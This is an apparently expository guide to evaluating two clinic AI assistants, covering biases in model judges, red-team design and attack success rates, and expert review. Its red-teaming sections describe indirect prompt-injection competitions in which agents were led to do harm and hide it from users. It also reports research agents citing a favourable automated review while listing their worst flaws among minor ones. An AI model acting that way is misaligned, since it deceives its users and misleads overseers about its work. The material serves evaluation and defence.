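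The two studies of model judges reach different results because Huang and Zhou measured agreement with reviewers on ordinary papers, while Tripathi and colleagues measured whether a deliberate change in style altered the verdict. A judge can agree with people equally well in both formats and still be easier to distract in one of them. But when Benton and Gallacher's examiners compared essays, they favoured long ones no more than the principal examiner did when marking. Those examiners were experienced, though, and nobody had rewritten the essays to mislead them.

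For the clinic, the risk of distraction matters more than the small differences in ordering, because a supplier can easily make an assistant sound more confident. This is another reason to follow Yan's advice to score objective qualities directly when a model is the judge. The clinic should set the pass mark using replies that clinicians have already graded, because a model's 7 out of 10 may not mean the same as a clinician's.

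### Biases in comparisons

A model judge may favour an answer because it comes first or last. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) keep the winner if one run gives a winner and the other a tie, and record a tie if the two runs give different winners.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for a judge's preference for longer ones. When Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both orders, the more elaborate rewrite still reversed 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for scores. In the test with formatting rules, they told the judges to ignore length, but the smaller judges still often preferred the wordier answer.

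Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. Pombal and colleagues found this self-preference was considerably stronger in comparisons than in rubric or direct scoring. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own answer more easily when another model's is next to it.

### Biases in rubric scoring

Self-preference persists when a judge marks one answer at a time. Pombal and colleagues separated bias from deserved praise by using tasks that a program can check and looking only at criteria that an answer had failed. They counted how often each judge wrongly marked these criteria as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On 541 prompts with checkable instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.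 On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but this matters less because GPT-5 judged about 97% of the test results correctly and rarely passed failed code from any model.

Programs can't check most medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference for HealthBench. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4. The bias affected penalties more than positive criteria, and criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. The clinic's most important criterion is an emergency referral, so this bias could affect it directly. Some judges had the opposite bias. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was less likely to mark its own failures as passes than those of unrelated models. On the instructions that a program could check, a majority vote of judges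 from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

The order of the options in a rubric can also affect the score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges a rubric describing five possible scores. They varied the order so that each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position about 20% of the time. When judging news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B leaned the other way, choosing the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias.

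The order of the options can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues had judges score four candidate answers to each prompt, once with the usual order of options and once averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, because even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. When several answers have nearly the same score, a tiny change is enough to put a different one first.

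When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, their order also affects the scores. In the worst case, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Five of the six judges showed the least position bias with three or five options, so yes-or-no criteria don't avoid the problem.

Xu and colleagues found that telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but averaging scores over different orders improved agreement with people. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. The improvement was mostly limited to strongly biased judges, so the clinic should measure the bias before paying for extra runs.

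### How much the choice of judge matters

A good rubric may reduce the differences between judges. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, kept the rubrics fixed and varied the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. More expensive models from the same two families gave almost the same scores.

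Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer hardly changed reliability, which went from 0.880 to 0.888, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. More reasoning effort also began to help the judges, because they now had to work out the answers themselves.

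Huang and Zhou's model had no official answer for the papers it rated, and repeated ratings of the same paper had a reliability of only 0.417. This is consistent with Lin's result, though the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A patient's message has no official answer either, but a clinician can write one for each test message, stating the level of care the patient needs and the questions a reply must include. That may improve the grading more than paying for a stronger judge.

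Lin found no bias towards long answers. One family of models wrote 2.3 times as much as the other and scored about the same. Longer answers to a given question did tend to score higher, but probably because they covered more of the rubric.

Lin also found no self-preference, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the answers lost only about 13% of the marks. Each family of judges gave the two families of answers average scores within 1.2% of full marks of each other. A judge that restored a tenth of the marks its own family had lost would raise that family's average by only 1.3% of full marks. Pombal and colleagues would be more likely to detect this bias because they looked only at failures.

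Lin used no human markers. The judges gave every empty answer sheet zero and the official answers 99% on average, so their scores were right at both ends of the scale. That doesn't show whether a human examiner would have agreed with their scores for the answers in between.

### Checking a model judge

Biases vary so much between models that the clinic has to test its own judge with the exact prompt and rubric it plans to use. Two clinicians should independently grade a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their grades are a better check on the judge than patients' votes because a judge can agree with patients and still miss clinical errors.

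The sample should resemble the replies the judge will grade later, because agreement depends on how much the replies differ. In Huang and Zhou's study, kappa for the comparison scores was 0.267 on papers spread evenly across the scale, but 0.076 on all submissions, where many papers were close to the pass mark. The clinic also needs enough failures from each assistant to see whether the judge catches them. If 30% of replies fail a criterion, the clinic needs about 170 replies per assistant to find 50 failures. If it changes the judge's prompt after seeing the results, it should test the new prompt on a fresh sample.

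Agreement between the clinicians shows how well the judge could reasonably do. Suppose the two clinicians have a kappa of 0.55 with each other, and the judge has kappas of 0.50 and 0.53 with them. The judge then agrees with each clinician almost as well as they agree with each other. The same results would be poor if the clinicians' own kappa were 0.85. The clinic should compare the judge with each clinician separately, because agreement with a verdict they reached together would probably be higher and overstate the judge's performance. Huang and Zhou also report a human baseline. A single reviewer, compared with the average of the others, had a kappa of 0.341, about three times that of their best method on the full set. If the clinicians barely agree with each other, the clinic should fix the rubric before concluding that the judge is at fault.

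The next test is to change things that shouldn't affect the verdict. For comparisons, the clinic swaps the order of the replies and counts how often the winner changes. For rubrics, it shuffles the options and the criteria and, if the scores change, averages them over three to five orders. Grading one criterion at a time avoids the effect of criterion order, but Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with that method, so the clinic may want to try both. The clinic can also rewrite some failing replies in a more confident tone and count how many now pass. Two quick extra checks are whether the judge fails an empty reply and passes a clinician's model answer.

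The clinic should also run the same prompt several times. If the verdicts vary, their average will be steadier than any single verdict, but averaging won't remove a systematic error.

Finally, the clinic should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each assistant. Suppose both assistants urge urgent care in 70% of the replies that should, and the judge belongs to the same model family as assistant B. These figures are invented:

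| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Failures that the judge wrongly passes | 10% | 30% |
| Passes that the judge wrongly fails | 0% | 0% |
| Pass rate that the judge reports | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the judge's verdicts that are correct | 97% | 91% |

The judge is right 94% of the time overall, yet it gives B a six-point lead that doesn't exist. If the clinic knows the error rates, it can estimate the true pass rate $p$ from the reported rate $q$:

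$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

Here $f$ is the share of failures that the judge wrongly passes, and $m$ is the share of passes that it wrongly fails. For B, this gives $(0.79 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.30) = 0.70$, the true rate. The same correction works when a model judge decides whether red-team attacks succeeded.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the clinic estimates $f$ from 50 failures, a result of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points. B's true pass rate could then be from about 63% to 75%, even if the reported 79% were exact. It is better to use a judge from an unrelated family, or a majority vote of several, and correct only the remaining error. The clinic should record the judge's version and repeat these checks whenever the judge, its prompt or either assistant changes.

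## Running a red-team exercise and reading its results

The clinic's third question was whether anyone can push either assistant into giving dangerous advice. A red-team exercise can prove that a failure exists, for example with a saved conversation in which assistant B tells a patient with a probable heart attack to stay at home. It can also produce an attack success rate, such as "testers achieved 12 of 40 goals against B". The clinic can act on the conversation immediately, without knowing how often the failure occurs. The rate is a measurement that depends on the goals, the number of attempts and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues mainly criticize such rates, and they accept that red-teaming is useful for finding failures, including kinds that nobody had thought of.

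The clinic should decide before it starts whether testers are looking for proof or measuring a rate. Testers looking for proof should pursue whatever seems promising and drop goals that seem hopeless. Testers measuring a rate have to make the same number of attempts at every goal with both assistants, even if a goal seems hopeless. A sensible compromise is to let testers explore freely for a few days, then run a separate, fixed set of attempts to measure the rate.

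### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, has run some of the largest human red-teaming exercises. It pays members of the public to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies sponsored. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that focused on indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach an agent through material it reads, such as an email, rather than from its user.

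| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The rates in the last row are nearly equal, but this is weak evidence about whether agents became safer, because the two competitions used different models and rules. The earlier one included direct attacks through the chat window. In the later one, an attack usually counted only if the agent did the harm and hid it from its user.

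In the later competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The gap is smaller when counting goals instead of attempts. Participants achieved all 37 scored goals at least once against Gemini and 13 against Claude, less than a threefold difference. In the 2025 competition, counting goals would have shown no difference, because participants achieved every goal against every model.

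These models are now old, and Gray Swan has kept repeating the exercise with newer ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

### The threat model and the success criteria

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can see and change, and how much effort they can spend. The clinic's most likely attackers are patients who want a particular answer, relatives who think the patient is fussing, and outsiders who want an embarrassing screenshot. All of them can reach the assistant only through the public chat window. If the clinic later lets the assistant read letters that patients upload, the threat model will also have to cover whoever writes the letters.

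Dziemian and colleagues define their threat model unusually explicitly. The attacker controls a fixed part of one document or web page, sees the conversation so far, and knows exactly which harmful action to bring about, but gets only one turn. Real attackers would usually know less, so the researchers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That claim is too strong for determined attackers, because the rates average over everyone's attempts, including clumsy first tries.

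The goals also need checking, because some goals labelled harmful aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that tested models on 160 supposedly forbidden questions and reported a success rate above 0.80 for the political ones on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten political questions, might break it for seven, and would be acceptable for two. The clinic would make the same mistake if it counted "names a painkiller" as a harmful goal when its own leaflet recommends one.

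For each goal, the clinic writes down what counts as success. "Gives dangerous advice" is too vague. "Tells a patient with one of the listed emergencies to wait or to treat it at home" is better, although the clinic still has to decide whether a reply counts if it also mentions the emergency department. Such details can change the rate a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the remaining criteria, such as hiding the action, so its rate was 8.5%.

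### Attackers, access and time

The clinic's testers should include somebody with security experience, a few patients, and a nurse, who knows which advice is dangerous. Testing two assistants on 40 goals, with 20 attempts at each goal, would take 1,600 attempts, or about 133 hours at five minutes each.

The assistants should appear under neutral labels and in random order, so that testers don't try harder against the one they distrust. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, but participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between that number and the success rate of attacks on a model. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, which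 may have raised the success rate against it, because participants had already had weeks to learn what worked on other models.

For the same reason, half of the clinic's testers should start with assistant A and half with B. Otherwise the assistant tested second will look worse because the testers will use what they learned from the first.

### What the testers are told

Instructions to testers can change the result even when the system, the attacker and the method stay the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which the instructions differed. Some instructions were a single line and others ran to several hundred words. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and some instructions never explained what would count as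 harm.

To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 had usable results.

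| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / as one specific outcome | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Switching from one kind of harm to another also changed the odds of success, typically by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching the target model. If the success rate started at 15%, changes of that size would raise it to about 18% and 19% respectively. An evaluator could therefore mistake the effect of a change in the instructions for a difference between two systems.

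The evidence is weaker for examples and definitions than for the kind of harm and the level of detail. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so another difference between the texts could explain the gap. The effect of detail also varied with the kind of harm. Naming a more specific physical harm lowered the success rate, while naming the most specific psychological harm raised it. No humans took part, and the properties in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. But the main patterns reappeared when a stronger commercial model wrote the attacks.

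The clinic should use the same instructions for both assistants and publish those instructions with the rate. If it also wants to find as many kinds of failure as possible, it can give some testers a broad brief and others a specific one. The plan should still include the definition, even though the rate is lower with definitions, because the judges need it.

### Logging, adjudication and severity

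Testers should save every attempt, including the failures, since failures make up most of the success rate's denominator. Each record needs the goal, the full conversation, the assistant's version and settings, the tester, the attempt number and each judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a misleading rate often can't be corrected afterwards without such detailed records. They had to run new experiments because the logs of earlier studies weren't enough.

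The competition data show why the log should include failed attempts. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The 8,648 successes were 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions but only 3.2% of all attempts. If the clinic's testers hand in only their promising conversations, the assistants will look several times more vulnerable than they are.

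Two clinicians should then read every apparent success without knowing which assistant wrote it. They should also read a sample of the apparent failures, because a judge can miss dangerous advice. In the 2025 competition, automated judges gave quick verdicts and government experts reviewed appeals. Appeals were probably better at correcting wrongly rejected attacks than wrongly accepted ones, because participants had little reason to contest a verdict in their favor.

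Severity should be recorded separately, because a success rate counts a slightly wrong dose the same as a missed heart attack. For each confirmed success, the clinicians can note what would happen to a patient who followed the advice, and the testers can note how much skill and time the attempt took. A dangerous reply is more urgent if any worried patient might trigger it than if it takes an expert two hours to produce.

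### Retesting after a repair

Majumdar and colleagues say an organisation doesn't have to fix every problem its red team finds, but it should track them all, deal with the most serious first, and check that each repair works without causing new problems. They argue that an exercise without this follow-up is only for show.

Checking a repair takes more than one run, because the same message can succeed once and fail the next time. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, and many failed against the same model they had originally beaten. Suppose an attack on assistant B worked in half of its runs before the supplier's repair. One harmless reply afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked, but five in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had changed nothing. If the attack had worked in only one run in ten, the clinic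 would need 29 harmless replies for similar confidence. The testers should therefore rerun each successful attack several times before the repair to estimate how often it works.

A repair may also block one wording and leave the underlying weakness in place, so the testers need time to attack the repaired assistant again. Somebody should also check on ordinary messages that it hasn't started sending people to hospital unnecessarily. The clinic can then add the successful attacks to the tests it runs on every new version.

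### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates meaningfully. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A difference in the number of attempts is enough to violate the first condition.

One of their examples is a study of two attack methods on the same model, Llama 2 13B. The study reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that its own method was more effective. But for that method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising one, while the rival method got a single response. If an attempt has probability $p$ of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

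$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. For the same goal on the same system, a tester could therefore truthfully report a 1% success rate for a single attempt or a 98% success rate for an attacker who can make 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating unaltered requests 50 times achieved 83% of goals on a smaller Llama 2 model. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, but it used a different judge. A team that claims its testers have found a clever method should check how well they would have done by repeating the unaltered requests.

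The formula can't be used to work backwards from an average, because some goals are much harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark for three different numbers of attempts. The last column shows what the formula would give if every goal were equally hard.

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
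|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The reported rate rises much more slowly than the formula predicts. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of the goals and never on the other half. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, but testers who make 100 attempts at each goal will still achieve only about half of them. The clinic should report the share of goals that its testers achieved within one, five and 20 attempts, since it can't calculate the other two from the first.

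Some researchers instead count an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that this rule can sharply lower the measured success rate even though the attack is no weaker. An attack that works half the time would pass a test requiring ten successes in ten runs only about one time in a thousand.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts in the competition succeeded, compared with 4.7% of single attempts on the benchmark, which used strong attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. All three are single-attempt rates for the same model, but the highest is more than nine times the lowest.

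The setting can make an even larger difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

Companies' published red-teaming results are hard to compare. VentureBeat compared safety documents up to those for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four kinds of agent task, some of them for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of task, based on known attacks, and Google had published none. Differences between the published percentages would mostly reflect how each company designed its tests.

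Red-team results can be compared across models when one evaluator tests them all in the same way. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes such a comparison, in which the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts on one benchmark was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are reasonable evidence about those models on that benchmark, provided the judge was equally accurate for all of them.

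### How the judge distorts a success rate

In one test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave attacks a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared three ways of judging eight attack methods on three models. The average success rate was 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on the judging procedure. The ranking of the attack methods also changed, but the most vulnerable model stayed the same.

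The effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts,

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Attacks succeed against each system half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. These error rates fit their example:

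| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B appears 14 points more vulnerable, and the judge's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it is the same for both systems. The clinic's correction for its rubric judge also works here. It subtracts the FPR from the reported rate, then divides the result by the TPR minus the FPR. The corrected rate is $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50$ for A and $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50$ for B. If the correction produces a negative number, either the estimated error rates don't fit the new data or the true rate is too close to zero to measure this way.

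False positives distort the results most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The reported success rate will be almost 6%, and about 85% of the reported successes will be false. Clinicians can remove most of these by reading every reported success, which is manageable because the clinic's 1,600 attempts will produce fewer than 100.

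The more attempts testers make at a goal, the more likely the judge is to wrongly count it as achieved. Even if an assistant is perfectly safe, a judge that wrongly reports a success in 1% of replies will make testers appear to achieve 98% of their goals if they make 392 attempts at each and the judge's errors are independent. Before the clinic believes a high success rate after many attempts, it should read the conversation behind each goal counted as achieved.

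### What finding nothing means

Suppose the clinic draws 300 emergency messages at random from those its patients have sent, and assistant A handles all of them safely. If A failed on 1% of such messages, a sample of 300 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The clinic can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of messages.

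This limit doesn't apply to 300 failed attacks, because testers choose their attempts and many of them will be variations on one idea. The next attacker will choose differently, and may know something the testers didn't. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, none of the selected attacks that had succeeded against the model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that had tested Claude with only those attacks would have found no successful attacks, even though other participants had already found 44 attacks in the same collection that beat it.

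Even a typical set of attempts can miss a small weakness. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at a rate of 0.5%, so 100 average attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. For every model, successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so a longer competition would probably have produced more.

In a more recent case, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the attack success rate could be as high as 2.3%. They weren't a random sample, so the result is best read as good performance on those 129 scenarios.

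If the clinic's testers find nothing, the clinic should report their goals, number of attempts, access, time and instructions. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that testers weren't instructed to look for. The clinic can make the result more informative by including an older assistant with known weaknesses, under a neutral label. If the testers break the older assistant but not A, they were probably capable of finding something. If they break neither, the result may reflect the testers' ability more than A's safety.

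Majumdar and colleagues recommend pairing red-teaming with systematic testing, and they treat red-teaming as one part of testing and verifying a system. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the later competition. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that fixed tests need competitions alongside them, because models become more resistant to known attacks while real attackers keep looking for new ones.

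For the clinic, systematic testing means running both assistants on a random sample of real messages and on a planned set that covers each emergency and each common way of describing it. If the red team finds that B plays down chest pain when a relative has dismissed it, the clinic can count how many of its real messages mention a relative's opinion and test B on a random sample of those messages.

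## Using domain experts as reviewers

The clinic still doesn't know whether the assistants' advice is clinically sound. To find out, it asks clinicians to read a sample of ordinary conversations and decide whether the advice meets its standard of care. Clinicians are expensive, and they disagree more than most people expect. The clinic should use them where their knowledge changes the verdict, and design the review to measure their disagreement.

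### When expertise changes the answer

Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant writes that she has a severe headache and blurred vision, and the assistant tells her to rest, drink water and see a doctor if the headache lasts. A lay reader would probably accept this advice, because it is sensible for an ordinary headache. An obstetrician would fail the reply, because in pregnancy these symptoms can mean pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for women in India that treats this combination as a crisis during pregnancy and as a same-day problem after the birth.

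Three clinicians reviewed 59 of that chatbot's answers and found serious correctness errors in two. In one, the chatbot treated slow fetal growth as possibly normal without stressing that the patient needed an examination. In the other, it gave reassurance that depended on the stage of pregnancy, which the user hadn't mentioned. A reader has to know what a good answer would have contained to notice either error. The clinicians didn't consider either one a safety problem. Two errors in 59 answers are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 12%.

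Some professional standards are also hard to write down in advance. According to Jha and colleagues, neither the technical nor the medical experts could name all the right criteria at first. Many emerged only as they discussed drafts of the system. One rule was that the chatbot must not speculate about the sex of the fetus. An early version of their model judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked India-specific guidelines as wrong and rated fluent, unsupported claims above an honest "I don't know". Agreement improved substantially when the researchers gave the judge the relevant guideline passages and told it to check the claims against them.

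### When experts reject work that passed a test

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared expert review with automatic tests in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to software. In SWE-bench Verified, models write changes to fix real problems in open-source projects, and an automated grader tests each one. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 changes from five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

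The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore measured the models against that figure, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

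The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. Automatic tests can also reject correct changes. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific solution. METR looked for such cases and found a wrongly rejected change on only one of 27 problems.

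Experts can also tell which faults matter most. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the programming, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

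One outside automatic reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of these papers, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports, but the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. Those reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but they listed the worst ones, such as hand-picked data, among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The human reviewers had worked on the same questions for months and could see which faults were fatal. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. This evidence is early because it covers only two papers, with one human reviewer for each.

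### Selecting, blinding and calibrating the reviewers

Reviewers should be people who do the work in question. The clinic's assistants give first advice on any symptom, so general practitioners and triage nurses would be better reviewers than a cardiologist for most messages. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer scientists compare AI-written research ideas, and assigned each comparison to someone who had reported expertise in its topic. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, used stricter selection. The professionals who wrote its tasks needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The clinic could write its own quiz from ten replies whose faults it already knows.

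Even good reviewers will see cases they lack the expertise to judge. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, let ten physicians abstain in such cases, and the physicians did so more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine model judges given the same option abstained in no more than 0.51% of cases. The clinic should let its reviewers abstain and report how often they do, because a reply that nobody felt able to judge shouldn't count as a pass.

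Like the patients who vote, reviewers shouldn't know which assistant wrote a reply, but style can reveal it. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. At the end, the clinic can ask reviewers to guess which assistant wrote each reply. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the clinic should report that.

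Mixing in replies that the clinic's own nurses wrote to the same messages also helps, because they provide a baseline, as METR's human changes did. If the reviewers fail 10% of the nurses' replies, a 12% failure rate for assistant B suggests that it did almost as well as the nurses.

The next step is calibration, which works like the rubric pilot. The reviewers separately judge the same 20 or so replies, then agree on a rule for recurring disputes. For instance, one doctor may fail every reply that doesn't say when to seek further help, while another passes such replies if the complaint is minor. Calibration can also produce agreement for a bad reason, such as junior staff adopting the senior doctor's opinion, so the clinic should keep the verdicts from before the discussion. Philipp and colleagues gave their physicians written guidelines but no calibration, so their agreement figures show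 what guidelines alone can achieve.

### Double review, adjudication and reporting

Two clinicians should judge each reply without seeing each other's verdicts. Having a larger group judge some of the same replies gives a better estimate of agreement. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, all ten physicians rated the answers to 200 questions, and two physicians rated the answers to each of the other 3,600. On a smaller scale, the clinic could have four clinicians judge 50 of its 300 replies and two judge each of the other 250. That takes 700 judgements, compared with 1,200 if all four judged every reply.

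Someone then has to settle split verdicts. When Philipp and colleagues' first two physicians didn't produce a majority, the tenth physician rated the answers independently, and that rating counted as another vote. Alternatively, the adjudicator can read both reviewers' reasons, which is quicker when one of them has overlooked a fact, but the adjudicator may side with whoever argued better. Either way, the result is one more opinion, so the clinic should keep the original verdicts too.

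Suppose both clinicians pass 240 of the 300 replies, both fail 21, and they split on 39. The adjudicator fails 24 of those 39, so the final failure rate is 45 out of 300, or 15%. But only 7% of replies were failed by both reviewers, while 20% were failed by at least one. Their kappa is about 0.44, if each was the stricter one in about half the splits. The director should see these figures and the reasons for the 39 splits, because the clinic can correct a verdict if a reviewer missed a drug interaction, but has to choose a policy if the reviewers disagree about how cautious to be.

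### GDPval: expert review in pairs

GDPval combines expert judges with pairwise comparison. Its public part contains 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and most of the deliverables are files such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. For each task, someone from the task's occupation reads the request and the source files, then ranks unlabelled deliverables from models and from a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three graders judged each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

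These votes are more informative than most preference votes because they compare the model with a competent professional, and a model that matches one is probably useful. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, which is now old, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The result is still relative, because the professional's work may be poor on some tasks. The clinic could compare each assistant's replies with a nurse's in the same way, as long as it also asked the reviewers whether either reply was unsafe.

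Patwardhan and colleagues had the graders explain their choices, so the results also show why models lost. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

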